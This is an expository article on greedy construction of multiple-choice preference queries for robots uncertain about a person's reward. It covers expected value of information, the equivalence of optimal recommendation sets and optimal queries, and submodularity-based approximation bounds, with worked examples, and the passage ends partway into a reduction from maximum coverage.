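# Greedy construction of query sets for learning what a person wants: the method, its guarantee and its cost

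## A robot that does not know the reward and may ask one question

Preference elicitation is the area of artificial intelligence research that studies how to find out what a person wants by asking. A machine that acts for somebody, say by choosing a route or steering a robot, needs a measure of how good each outcome is for that person, and usually it has only a partial one. It can learn more by asking questions, but people have limited patience for them, so the choice of question matters. In a multiple-choice question, a common format, the machine shows a few options and the person picks the one she likes best. Greedy construction chooses these options one at a time, always adding the one that helps most given what is already in the set. Under certain conditions, a theorem guarantees that the finished set is not far from the best set of the same size.

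This method draws on research in recommender systems and robot planning. In recommender systems, Viappiani and Boutilier studied short lists of products from which a customer chooses, in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (2010) and *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (2020). In robot planning, *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2017) applied the greedy idea to options that are whole plans of behaviour, which are far too numerous to list.

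### An uncertain reward

The Markov decision process is the standard model for making a sequence of decisions when outcomes are partly random. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of reaching each next state after a given action in a given state) and a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. The main test problem of Zhang and colleagues is a typical example. A robot starts at the southern edge of a 5-by-30 grid and can step north, north-east or north-west. 5% of the time, it lands in one of those three cells at random, regardless of the action it chose. Some cells contain rocks. The rocks the person wants carry a positive reward, and every other rock carries a reward of -1.

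A policy is a rule that says what to do in every state. Its value under a reward function r is the total reward one can expect from following it from the start:

V(π, r) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here the policy π chooses the actions a₀, a₁ and so on, and the transition probabilities generate the states that follow s₀. If the robot knows r, computing the policy with the highest value is routine.

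The robot often does not know the reward function r. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, give three reasons why people find r hard to write down: they must turn likes and dislikes into precise numbers, they must do so for every state and action, and they easily confuse the reward of being in a state with the value of the states it leads to. A person may also have left out situations that she thought unlikely but that later arise.

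In a reward-uncertain decision process, the machine has a list of n reward candidates, r1 to rn, one of which is the person's true reward. It also has a belief b, which gives each candidate a probability. Ramachandran and Amir, for example, derive such a belief from an expert's actions in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The machine knows everything else about the process. The assumption that the true reward is on the list matters because a function missing from the list has probability zero, and no answer can raise it.

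### The best plan without asking

Suppose first that the machine has to act on its belief alone. The expected value of a policy is then its value under each candidate, weighted by the candidate's probability:

V(π, b) = Σ b(r) · V(π, r), summed over the candidates r

To find the best policy, the machine can replace its n candidate reward functions with their mean, r̄(s, a) = Σ b(r) · r(s, a), and solve an ordinary decision process. This works because, for any fixed policy, the expected number of times the machine visits each state and takes each action there depends on the policy and the transition probabilities, but not on the reward. The policy's value is the sum of these counts multiplied by the rewards, so averaging the values over the candidates gives the same number as averaging the rewards first. Cohn, Maxim and colleagues note in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*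 that this shortcut is only an approximation if the transition probabilities are uncertain too and the machine can return to states it has left.

A small example makes this concrete. There are four equally likely reward candidates and, to keep the arithmetic short, only four available policies.

| Policy | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
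| B | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 21 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 10.5 |
| M | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Without asking, the robot does best with policy M, which has an average reward of 12. C beats M under r1 and r3, A beats it under r2, and B beats it under r4, but M has the highest average because it does tolerably well under all four candidates. A robot that learned the true candidate for certain would get 21, 20, 21 or 20, which averages 20.5. Complete knowledge of the reward is therefore worth 8.5, and no question can be worth more.

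### Putting a question and pricing it

A policy query shows the person a set q of k policies and asks which one she prefers. Zhang and colleagues assume that she is certain of her own preferences and answers without noise, so she always names the policy with the highest value under her true reward. If two policies tie, she names the one listed earlier. Real people make mistakes, which weaken some of the results, but the noiseless case shows the mechanism best.

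After the answer the machine updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Write b|π for the belief after the person has picked π:

b|π (r) = P(π picked, given r) · b(r) / P(π picked)

If answers are noiseless, the first factor is either 1 or 0, because each candidate fully determines which option the person picks. The update then removes every candidate under which the person would have picked a different option, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

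Now the machine plans again. Write best(b) for the highest expected value that any available policy reaches under belief b. The expected posterior utility (EPU) of a question is the value the machine can expect once it has heard the answer and switched to the best policy given that answer. The expected value of information (EVOI) is the improvement over not asking:

EPU(q) = Σ P(π picked) · best(b|π), summed over the policies π in q

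EVOI(q) = EPU(q) − best(b)

Since best(b) is the same for every question, the question with the highest EPU also has the highest EVOI.

If the machine asks the question {A, B}, the person picks A under r1 and r2 and B under r3 and r4, so each answer has probability one half. If she picks A, the reward must be r1 or r2. Policy A is then worth 20 for certain, compared with 12 for M and 10.5 for C, so the machine follows A. If she picks B, the machine follows B by the same reasoning, and B is also worth 20. The EPU is therefore 20, and the EVOI is 20 − 12 = 8.

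The question {M, C} does less well. The person picks C under r1 and r3, and C is then worth 21. She picks M under r2 and r4, and nothing beats M's 12 because A and B each have only an even chance of yielding 20. The EPU is (21 + 12)/2 = 16.5 and the EVOI is 4.5. The method used by Cohn and colleagues gives the same figure by averaging the gain from each answer, which is the value of the new plan minus the value of the old plan, both measured under the new belief. The gain is 9 if she answers C and 0 if she answers M, so the average is 4.5.

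The machine may follow a policy that the person did not pick or even see. Suppose it shows her {A, M}. If she prefers M, the reward must be r3 or r4, and the machine follows B, which earns 20. This question also has an EPU of 20. A machine that followed whichever policy she picked would average only 16 on it. That average is the expected utility of selection, a simpler quantity that is also useful.

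Leaving aside the burden on the person, asking a question never lowers the robot's expected reward. Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014) derive this from Jensen's inequality in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*. Intuitively, the robot can always ignore the answer and keep its old plan. But asking usually takes some of the person's attention. If interrupting them is as bad as losing 5 points, {A, B} is still worth asking and {M, C} is not.

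### Why the target is the plan and not the uncertainty

A natural alternative is to ask the question that removes the most uncertainty about the reward. Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, in bits. Four equally likely candidates have two bits of entropy, and a question that splits them in half removes one. Here are four yes-or-no questions about the candidates in the example, with both measures for each.

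| Question | Bits removed | EPU | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it r1 or r2? | 1 | 20 | 8 |
| Is it r1 or r3? | 1 | 16.5 | 4.5 |
| Is it r1 or r4? | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Is it r1? | 0.81 | 15.25 | 3.25 |

The questions in the top three rows reduce entropy by the same amount, although one is worth 8 points and another nothing. Asking whether the reward is r1 or r4 halves the list, but M remains the best policy after either answer, so the machine does what it would have done without asking. Asking about r1 alone removes less uncertainty but is worth more. Even after the best question in the table, if the answer is "r1 or r2", a full bit of uncertainty remains and the optimal policy could be either A or C. Settling that would add half a point.

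Zhang and colleagues describe a less artificial case, in which a machine learns how a person wants it to drive. It has five candidates, including a careful driver, a driver who likes hitting other cars, and careful drivers who favour the left or the right lane. A good two-option question pairs the path down the middle with a path on one side, because the preference between them settles the most important point, whether the person wants a collision. An older heuristic picks the two paths that lie farthest apart, the left-most and the right-most, and the preference between those does not settle it.

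Viappiani and Boutilier also do not try to reduce uncertainty for its own sake. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) builds the same principle into its formulation. It groups hypotheses into overlapping regions by decision and does not try to distinguish between hypotheses in the same region. More recently, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses the same criterion, scoring a question by the reward an assistant can expect from acting after it gets the answer, adjusted for the cost of asking.

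Recent work still uses entropy to choose questions. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requests human feedback on the actions whose optimality is most uncertain. Reducing uncertainty about the reward function is also the right goal when someone wants the function itself, perhaps to understand how an animal behaves. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a criterion for that purpose, and notes that using it may lead to questions about states the learner already knows to avoid. Those questions don't help a machine that only needs a good plan.

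EVOI as defined here assumes that no further question will follow. If the robot could ask two questions, the worthless one in the table could become useful, because asking "r1 or r4?" and then "r1 or r2?" identifies the true candidate.

### Too many sets to try

A policy query is only one kind of question with k possible answers. The machine could ask about a single reward number, or about a trade-off between time and money, and one might worry that the best question is of some such other kind. For a single question, Cohn and colleagues proved in the same 2014 paper that this cannot happen. Given any question with k answers, work out the best policy after each answer, and ask the person to choose among those policies instead. The new question is worth at least as much as the old one. In the example, "Is it r1?" leads to C after a yes and to B after a no. Showing {B, C} instead raises the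 EPU from 15.25 to 16.5. (Under r2 both policies are worth nothing, and the tie goes to B.)

So the machine can confine its search to sets of k policies. But a process with only 20 states and three actions in each has 3²⁰ policies, about 3.5 billion, even counting only those that never randomise. These form about 6 × 10¹⁸ pairs. To evaluate a pair, the machine has to compute the probability of each answer and the updated belief, then solve a new decision process for each updated belief. At a million pairs a second, the search would take about 190,000 years, and searching sets of three would take far longer. Viappiani and Boutilier had already called the optimisation of EVOI "usually computationally prohibitive" for product recommendation, where one can at least list the options.

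The machine needs a way to build the set with less computation, but such a method will sometimes miss the best set. Choosing {M, C} when {A, B} was available loses 3.5 points out of 20. A loss of that size may be acceptable, but a designer would want to know in advance how large it can get.

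## Why a good set to choose from is also a good question

Applying greedy construction to the EPU builds a policy query with little computation, but the query can be very poor because the EPU is a property of the whole question and cannot be divided among its options. To avoid this problem, Viappiani and Boutilier scored a set by its expected utility of selection (EUS), the value of following whatever the person picks. They proved that the set with the highest EUS is also a best possible question.

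### Why the EPU cannot be built up option by option

A question with only one option carries no information. If the robot shows only A, the person picks A whatever her reward function is. The robot's belief doesn't change, so it follows M for an expected 12, as it would have without asking. An option's marginal gain is the increase in a set's value from adding it, so A's marginal gain is 0 when the set is empty. If the set already contains M, adding A raises the EPU from 12 to 20, a gain of 8.

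The usual argument for greedy construction requires diminishing returns, meaning an option's marginal gain never grows as the set it joins gets larger. Here A's gain grows from 0 to 8. A robot that builds its question by EPU has no basis for choosing the first option, because A, B, C and M all score 12 on their own. If it starts with C, the best second option raises the score only to 16.5, and the robot can no longer reach 20.

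The EPU can also fall when the set grows. Suppose the robot has two further plans. One is worth 5 under r1 and r2 and nothing under r3 and r4, and the other is the reverse. Neither is worth following, but together they make a good question. The person picks the first under r1 and r2 and the second under r3 and r4, after which the robot follows A or B and earns 20. If M is added to the set, she picks it every time, because it is worth 12 under every candidate. The robot then learns nothing, and the EPU drops from 20 to 12.

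If the set had also included A, adding M would have left the EPU at 20, because she would pick A under r1 and r2 and M under r3 and r4. So M has a gain of −8 when added to the two weak plans alone and a gain of 0 when added to the larger set that includes A. Diminishing returns fail again, this time with two nonempty sets.

In each case, this happens because the policies in a question affect its EPU only by sorting the reward candidates into groups, one for each possible pick. The robot then makes a new plan for the group that matches the person's pick, so the quality of the displayed policies no longer matters. A new option can split a group, which helps, or it can attract picks from several groups and merge them, which may lose the information that distinguished them.

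### The value of letting the person choose

The EUS drops the fresh planning and counts the value of the picked policy itself:

EUS(q) = Σ P(π picked) · V(π, b|π), summed over the policies π in q

The EPU has the same form, with best(b|π) in place of V(π, b|π).

The formula becomes simpler if one groups its terms by reward candidate. V(π, b|π) is an average of V(π, r) with weights b|π(r), and Bayes' rule gives P(π picked) · b|π(r) = P(π picked, given r) · b(r). Substituting this and changing the order of the sums gives

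EUS(q) = Σ b(r) · [ Σ P(π picked, given r) · V(π, r) ]

where the outer sum runs over the candidates and the inner sum over the policies in q. With noiseless answers, only the term for the policy with the highest value under r survives in the inner sum:

EUS(q) = Σ b(r) · max V(π, r), with the maximum over the policies π in q

The robot can compute the EUS of a set from a table of values by averaging the set's highest entry in each column, using the belief as weights. For {M, C} these entries are 21, 12, 21 and 12, so the EUS is 16.5. The robot does not have to update its belief or compute a new plan.

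As Viappiani and Boutilier point out, this is the "expected max" criterion that Price and Messinger had used in 2005 to choose sets of products to recommend. One of Price and Messinger's examples concerns four laptops, which differ in battery life and processor speed. In an extreme version, half the customers are video editors who care only about speed, and the other half are travelling executives who care only about the battery. Each laptop has a score on each feature:

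| Laptop | Battery life | Speed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.525 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| x3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| x4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 |

A shop that ranks laptops by expected utility and shows the top two will offer x2 and x3. Each customer then finds something worth 0.6 to her. If the shop shows x1 and x4 instead, each customer finds something worth 1, although both laptops have a lower expected utility. To get a high EUS, the shop needs to show laptops that suit different people rather than two compromises.

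The EUS also avoids the problems that make it hard to build a set option by option using the EPU. Adding an option cannot lower the highest entry in any column, so under noiseless answers the EUS never falls as the set grows. The two weak plans have an EUS of 5, and adding M raises it to 12. The EUS also has diminishing returns, and the guarantee for greedy construction depends on this property.

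A smaller advantage is that the EUS does not depend on how the person breaks ties. The question {B, C} has an EPU of 16.5 if the person breaks the tie under r2 by choosing B, and 15.5 if they choose C. Its EUS is 15.5 either way.

### The proof that the two goals coincide

None of this would help if a set with a high EUS made a poor question. But if answers are noiseless and a set has the highest EUS of any set of size k, no other set of that size makes a better question. This isn't obvious, because a question can be informative without including good plans, as the example of the two weak plans shows. The proof takes three steps.

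First, the EUS of a set never exceeds its EPU. After each answer, the EUS uses the value of the policy the person picked, while the EPU uses the value of the best available policy under the same updated belief. The best policy is worth at least as much as the one she picked, so the EPU is at least as high.

The second step takes any set q and improves it. For each option π in q, let π′ be the best policy given that the person has picked π. Replace every π by its π′ and call the result T(q). The claim is that

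EUS(T(q)) ≥ EPU(q)

To see why, suppose the person's reward function is r, one of the candidates. If the robot asks q, she picks an option π and the robot responds by following π′, which earns V(π′, r). If the robot shows T(q) instead, π′ is one of her options. She picks the option with the highest value under r, so she gets at least V(π′, r). This holds for every candidate, so it also holds on average. The robot follows a policy from T(q) in both cases, but when it shows her T(q), she chooses the policy herself, knowing her own reward function, and the robot doesn't have to infer it from her answer to q.

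Finally, let q* be a set with the highest EUS among all sets of k policies, and let q be any other set of k. Putting the first two steps together gives

EPU(q) ≤ EUS(T(q)) ≤ EUS(q*) ≤ EPU(q*)

The first inequality is the second step of the proof, the middle one holds because no set has a higher EUS than q*, and the last one is the first step. So no set of k policies has a higher EPU than q*. If q is q*, the chain begins and ends with the same number, so EUS(q*) = EPU(q*), and the maximum EUS equals the maximum EPU.

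T(q) can contain fewer than k policies, because two different answers may lead the robot to the same plan. If answers are noiseless, the robot can bring the set up to k by adding any other policies, without lowering the EUS.

### What happens away from the optimum

The theorem equates the two maxima, but it doesn't imply that the EUS and the EPU are equal for every set. The following table gives both values for each of the six pairs in the example, along with the pair the replacement step produces.

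| Pair | EUS | EPU | Pair after replacement | EUS of the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 20 | 20 | {A, B} | 20 |
| {A, M} | 16 | 20 | {A, B} | 20 |
| {B, M} | 16 | 20 | {A, B} | 20 |
| {M, C} | 16.5 | 16.5 | {M, C} | 16.5 |
| {A, C} | 15.5 | 16.5 | {M, C} | 16.5 |
| {B, C} | 15.5 | 16.5 | {M, C} | 16.5 |

{A, B} has the highest EUS and, as the theorem guarantees, no pair has a higher EPU. But {A, M} and {B, M} are equally good questions and much worse sets to choose from, so the theorem's converse is false. A best question need not be a best set to choose from. The same is true in the laptop example. With only two types of customer, the choice between any two laptops reveals the type, so all six pairs are best questions. When Viappiani and Boutilier add a third type who weighs battery and speed almost equally, four of the six pairs still tie as the best question. In both versions,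 only {x1, x4} is also the best pair to choose from.

The EUS can even rank two questions in the wrong order. {M, C} has a higher EUS than {A, M} (16.5 against 16) but a lower EPU (16.5 against 20). A robot that only approximately maximises the EUS may therefore pass over a better question. However, the EPU of a set is at least its EUS, and the two have the same maximum, so a guarantee that a set reaches 90% of the highest EUS also guarantees that, as a question, it reaches at least 90% of the highest EPU.

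The replacement step never lowers a set's EUS or its EPU, so the robot can apply it repeatedly to improve a question. This is the idea behind the search method called query iteration. Cohn (2016), in *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, observes that the search must stop if the step is repeated only while it brings a strict improvement, because a finite number of policies makes a finite number of sets. However, the search may stop before it finds the best set. The step leaves {M, C} unchanged, because M is the best policy if she picks M and C is the best policy if she picks C, yet {A, B} is worth 3.5 more. In an extreme case, the step also leaves the set containing only M unchanged, though that set has no value as a question.

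When a set has this stable property, the robot has no further planning to do after the answer, because the policy the person picked is the best one given her pick. Cohn and colleagues' proof shows that at least one best question has the property, since replacing the options of any best question gives a set with the highest possible EUS. They write that every best question must have it, which is slightly too strong. {A, M} is a best question, but if she picks M, the robot should follow B.

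*Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) argues that a recommender system can use the same set to show a customer what she will probably like and to learn the most about her taste. Designers of such systems had assumed that these two aims conflict. If one set serves both, the system need not decide when to stop asking and start recommending. It can keep showing the best set, and the customer can stop whenever she sees something she wants. However, EVOI ignores later questions, and another set might prepare for them better.

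The other consequence is that a robot does not need to ask about plans it could never carry out, such as one that collects every rock on the grid. Given a question made of impossible plans, the replacement step always returns plans the robot can follow, with no loss of EPU. Viappiani and Boutilier consider this important in practice because behavioural decision scientists often criticise questions about hypothetical products.

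### Why no other kind of question does better

The same step explains the theorem that lets the robot search only among policy queries. In an example from Cohn and colleagues, a robotic car may be unsure whether to take a toll road. It could ask whether its passenger would rather arrive ten minutes earlier or save a dollar. But if one answer would send it down the toll road and the other down the free road, it can do at least as well by asking her to choose between the two roads.

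For the proof, take any question with k answers, and let πj be the best policy after answer j. Grouping the terms by reward candidate, as before, gives

EPU(question) = Σ b(r) · [ Σ P(answer j, given r) · V(πj, r) ]

with the inner sum over the k answers. For each candidate, the expression in brackets is a weighted average of the values of π1 to πk, and a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value in it. Putting the largest value in its place gives the EUS of the set {π1, …, πk}, which is at most the EPU of that set. So the choice among these k policies is worth at least as much as the original question.

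This short argument comes from Cohn's thesis. The 2014 paper's argument is longer and first groups the possible models of the world by how they rank the decisions. The thesis also shows that the central inequality holds even if π1 to πk come from an imperfect planner and are not the best policies after each answer. Letting the person choose among whatever plans the robot would attach to the answers is still at least as good as asking the original question.

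The theorem assumes a finite number of possible decisions but allows any belief, including one over a continuous range of reward functions or one that also covers uncertain transition probabilities. This generality makes it powerful, because there are infinitely many yes-or-no questions of the form "Is this reward above 0.5?" but only finitely many pairs of policies. The theorem also fixes the number of answers in advance. If the robot may show three policies, {A, B, C} has an EPU of 20.5, which is the value of knowing the reward function for certain. No question with two answers can match that in this example. When the robot asks several questions in a row, however, choices between single policies are no longer always enough.

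The proof also makes a less visible assumption, that the person answers the policy query without error by always picking the policy with the highest value. Answers to the original question can be arbitrarily unreliable, since the proof puts no condition on the probabilities P(answer j, given r). In practice, the original question may therefore be better than the policy query that replaces it. Suppose the person can reliably say whether her reward function is r1 or r2, a question worth 20, but finds policies A and B so hard to follow that she picks between them at random. Then {A, B} carries no information, and its EPU is 12. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their questions without considering how people understand and answer them, and they leave that problem to future work.

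## Diminishing returns and the guarantee for greedy selection

A robot that scores sets by their EUS must still compare an enormous number of them. Greedy construction replaces this search with k searches over single policies. The first finds the policy that is best on its own, and each later one finds the policy that raises the EUS most when added to the set. The robot never removes a policy it has chosen, so it cannot undo an early choice that turns out to be poor. Two properties of the EUS limit how much value it can lose this way.

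### Two properties of the EUS

A function that assigns a value to every set is monotone if adding an item never lowers the value. It is submodular if it has diminishing returns. Write f(S) for the value of a set S. Then f is submodular if, for every set S contained in a larger set Q, and every item x outside Q,

f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) ≥ f(Q ∪ {x}) − f(Q)

The left side is the marginal gain from adding x to the smaller set, and the right side is the gain from adding x to the larger set.

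To prove that the EUS has both properties under noiseless answers, it is enough to look at one reward candidate r at a time. Let m(S, r) be the highest value that any policy in S has under r. If the robot adds a policy π, this maximum rises by V(π, r) − m(S, r) when π beats everything in the set, and otherwise it stays where it is. The rise is never negative, which gives monotonicity. A larger set Q has a maximum at least as high as that of S, so π beats it by less or not at all, which gives diminishing returns. The EUS is an average of these maxima over the candidates, with the belief as weights. The weights are never negative, so both inequalities survive the averaging. Zhang and colleagues write the marginal gain of a policy in the same form:

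gain(π, S) = Σ b(r) · max( V(π, r) − m(S, r), 0 ), summed over the candidates r

Viappiani and Boutilier prove the result by cases. The new option may be the person's favourite in both enlarged sets, only in the smaller one, or in neither. It can't be her favourite only in the larger one, because that set contains everything in the smaller one.

The empty set has no highest value, so we set both m and the EUS of the empty set to 0. This causes no problems as long as no policy has a negative value.

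The table below gives the marginal gains in the running example.

| Policy | Gain when added to the empty set | Gain when added to {M} | Gain when added to {M, C} |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 10.5 | 4.5 | – |
| M | 12 | – | – |

A's gain falls from 10 to 4 to 2 as the set grows, whereas its gain in EPU could rise.

When k is 2 in the table's example, greedy construction adds M first because it has the highest expected value. C would then add 9 under r1 and 9 under r3, an average of 4.5 over the four candidates, while A and B would each add 8 under two candidates, an average of 4. The robot therefore chooses {M, C}, which has an EUS of 16.5, although the best pair, {A, B}, has an EUS of 20.

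Choosing M was the mistake. A person who can choose between A and B has no use for a compromise, and greedy construction cannot remove an option it has already added. The robot recovers some of the loss by adding A or B as the third option, which brings it to 18.5, compared with 20.5 for the best set of three, {A, B, C}.

### The theorem and its proof

Viappiani and Boutilier bound the loss with a theorem that Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978. It applies to any function that is monotone, submodular and zero for the empty set. For such a function, greedy construction of a set of k items reaches at least the fraction

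1 − ((k−1)/k)^k

of the value of the best set of k.

The proof compares the greedy set with the best set S*, whose value is OPT. Suppose the robot has chosen a set S of policies and has at least one more to choose. Imagine that it now adds all k policies of S* to S, one at a time. The resulting set contains S*, so by monotonicity its value is at least OPT, and the k gains add up to at least OPT − f(S).

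Each of those gains was measured after some other policies from S* had already been added to S. By diminishing returns, each policy would have gained at least as much if it had been added to S alone. The k policies' individual gains therefore add up to at least OPT − f(S), so at least one of them must be at least (OPT − f(S))/k. The robot doesn't know which policies are in S*, but it picks the policy with the largest gain overall, so its gain is also at least (OPT − f(S))/k.

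Every greedy step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the optimum, and leaves at most (k−1)/k of it. The gap is OPT at the start, since the empty set is worth nothing. After k steps,

OPT − f(greedy set) ≤ ((k−1)/k)^k · OPT

and rearranging gives the theorem. Nothing in the argument depends on which policy the robot takes when two have the same gain, as *Optimization of submodular functions* also points out.

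In the example, the first step must close at least half of the gap of 20, and M closes 12, leaving 8. Adding both A and B to {M} would close the remaining gap, and adding either one alone would gain 4. The second step must therefore gain at least 4, and C gains 4.5.

The guarantee factor is 75% for a set of two, 70.4% for three, 67.2% for five and 65.1% for ten. As the set size k grows, it approaches 1 − 1/e, about 63.2%, where e is the base of the natural logarithm. The person is no worse off with a longer list, even though the factor falls. The greedy set of three contains the greedy set of two and is worth at least as much, but it is measured against a better optimum.

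A guarantee for the EUS carries over to the EPU, so the same factor applies when the greedy set is used as a question. The EPU of {M, C} is therefore guaranteed to be at least 15, and it is actually 16.5.

The bound predates its use in preference elicitation. *Location of Bank Accounts to Optimize Float* (1977) proves it for a company that pays clients in many cities by cheque and wants the cheques to clear as slowly as possible. The company opens k bank accounts and pays each client from the account whose cheques clear most slowly in that client's city. The problem has the same form as the EUS, with clients in place of reward candidates and banks in place of policies. The paper states the bound as a relative error of at most ((k−1)/k)^k, which is always below 1/e.

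Two more results follow from the same proof. One lets the robot check how close a particular greedy set is to the best one. If no policy can add more than g to the finished set, then the best set of k is worth at most k · g more than the finished set. {M, C} is worth 16.5 and the largest further gain is 2, so no pair can be worth more than 16.5 + 2 · 2 = 20.5. Without knowing the best pair, the robot can conclude that {M, C} is worth at least 80% of the optimum, more than the 75% the theorem guarantees for every problem.

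The other result applies when the robot can show more options than there are in the set used for comparison. Each greedy step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best set of k. Three steps therefore leave at most an eighth of the original gap to the best pair, so a greedy set of three is worth at least 87.5% as much as that pair. In the example, it reaches 18.5 out of 20, or 92.5%.

### What the percentage refers to

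The guarantee applies to the total value the robot expects to obtain, much of which may have nothing to do with the question. If we add 100 to every entry in the example, the greedy pair scores 116.5 out of a possible 120, or 97%, up from 82.5%. But the robot makes the same choices and the question is no more useful, since its EVOI is still 4.5 and the best possible EVOI is still 8.

The guarantee becomes uninformative, because 75% of the optimal 120 is 90, and the robot already gets 112 by following M without asking anything. Reaching "at least 75% of the optimum" therefore doesn't show that the question is a good one.

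Even in the original example, the percentage makes the method look better than it is. Viappiani and Boutilier note that the best set of k options is worth at most k times as much as the best single option. So for k = 2, the best single option always has at least half the value of the best pair, even though a question with only one option has no value.

Subtracting a constant causes the opposite problem. If we subtract 12 from every entry, M is worth 0 under every candidate, the greedy pair scores 4.5 and the best pair scores 8. Greedy selection then achieves 56% of the best score, well below the 75% that the theorem seems to guarantee. The theorem no longer applies because some values are negative. Adding A to the empty set now lowers the EUS from 0 to −2, so the EUS is not monotone. Adding A to {M} raises the EUS by 4, so it does not have diminishing returns either.

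Negative values are common in planning. Zhang and colleagues state the guarantee for policy queries without restricting the sign of the values, though in their own grid world a robot loses a point for each unwanted rock it hits. Raising each candidate's column until its lowest entry is zero restores the theorem. This changes none of the greedy choices, because it raises the EUS of every nonempty set by the same amount. The 75% then refers to the gap between the optimum and a robot that always follows the worst available policy. This is a strange baseline, because adding a disastrous policy to the list increases the loss in points that the guarantee permits, even though neither the greedy set nor the best set would include that policy.

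The difficulty arises because a reward function has no natural zero. In a process that always runs for the same number of steps, adding 1 to every reward raises the value of every policy equally. This leaves the person's preferences unchanged but changes any percentage of total value.

### A bound on the improvement itself

The EVOI has a natural zero, the value of not asking. The standard argument gives a guarantee for it if we start counting after the first pick.

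The first policy in the greedy set is the best policy without asking, so the set's EUS at that point is best(b). The remaining gap is OPT − best(b). Since the highest EUS equals the highest EPU, this gap is exactly the highest EVOI that any question with k options can have. The robot has k − 1 picks left, and each closes at least 1/k of what remains. At the end,

OPT − EUS(greedy set) ≤ ((k−1)/k)^(k−1) · (highest EVOI)

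The EPU of the greedy set is at least its EUS, so

EVOI(greedy set) ≥ [ 1 − ((k−1)/k)^(k−1) ] · (highest EVOI)

The new factor is 50% for a question with two options, 55.6% for three, 59.0% for five and 61.3% for ten. As the number of options grows, it rises towards 63.2%, the limit that the guarantee factor approaches from above. With two options, only the second pick counts towards the improvement, because the first matches what the robot could do without a question.

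This bound holds whether the values are positive or negative, because the argument never uses the empty set. Adding a constant to every entry changes OPT and best(b) by the same amount, so the bound stays the same. In the example, the bound guarantees an EVOI of at least 4, and the greedy question has an EVOI of 4.5.

The 50% bound on the improvement is stronger than the usual 75% bound on the total. In the original example, it guarantees a total of 12 + 4 = 16, while the usual theorem guarantees 15. With 100 added to every entry, the two guarantees are 116 and 90. If all values are non-negative, the new bound is never weaker, because the best single policy is worth at least OPT/k, and substituting OPT/k for best(b) in the new bound gives the usual factor. The usual theorem does not use the value the robot can achieve without asking, which the robot already knows.

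A query set's EPU can also be well above its EUS. In the laptop example with two types of customer, greedy construction starts with one of the compromises, x2 or x3. If it starts with x2, it then adds x4. Viappiani and Boutilier give this pair an EUS of 0.8, compared with 1.0 for the best pair. It still has the highest possible EPU, because the shop can offer x1 to a video editor who picked x2. In the version with a third type of customer, the greedy pair is x3 and x1, which has 85% of the highest EUS and again the highest possible EPU.

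In another of their examples, with five options and a uniform belief over how a customer weighs two features, the greedy pair has an EUS of 0.662, and the optimum is 0.674. These small examples illustrate that the results of greedy construction can be well above the guaranteed minimum, but they can't establish how it performs in general.

### Problems in which greedy construction does no better

Neither bound can be improved for k = 2 without further assumptions. To see this, change two rows of the example.

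| Policy | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| M | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All four policies now have the same expected value. Suppose ties go against the robot and it starts with M. Each of the other policies would then add 10 under two candidates, which raises the EUS by 5. If the robot takes C, it ends with an EUS of 15, exactly 75% of the 20 it would have had with {A, B}.

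The EVOI is also exactly half of the best EVOI. If the person picks C, the robot follows C and earns 20. If she picks M, the reward is r2 or r4, and the robot can expect to earn at most 10. The EPU is therefore 15 and the EVOI is 5, while {A, B} has an EVOI of 10.

The example also works without unlucky ties. If M is worth 10.1 under every candidate and C is worth 20.1 where it was worth 20, the robot strictly prefers M first and then C. It reaches 15.1 out of 20, and an EVOI of 5 out of 9.9. Smaller changes bring both figures arbitrarily close to the bounds.

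For three options, suppose there are 81 equally likely reward candidates in three groups of 27. Each group has a specialist policy worth 1 under every candidate in that group and 0 elsewhere, so the three specialists together give the person a value of 1 whatever her reward function is. Three other policies cut across the groups. The first is worth 1 under nine candidates in each group, the second under six of the remaining 18 in each group, and the third under four of the remaining 12 in each group. At every step, the next cross-group policy adds exactly as much value as a specialist would. If every tie goes to the cross-group policy, the robot chooses all three and satisfies 27 + 18 + 12 = 57 of the 81 candidates, or 70.4%, which is the guarantee factor for k = 3.

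The robot could have satisfied 27 candidates without asking. The question adds 30 of a possible 54, or 55.6%, so the bound on the EVOI is tight here too. The same construction works for any k, with k groups of k^k candidates.

### Whether another method could promise more

Greedy construction fails on these examples, but a cleverer algorithm might solve them easily, so they don't show whether some efficient algorithm has a better guarantee on every problem. A result about covering points with sets largely settles that question.

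The maximum coverage problem is to choose k sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. This is a special case of maximising the EUS. Each element becomes an equally likely reward candidate, and each set becomes a policy worth 1 under the candidates it contains and 0 under the rest. The EUS of k policies is then the share of elements that the k sets cover. A decision process with a single state and one action for each set can represent the problem, so the difficulty doesn't come from planning.

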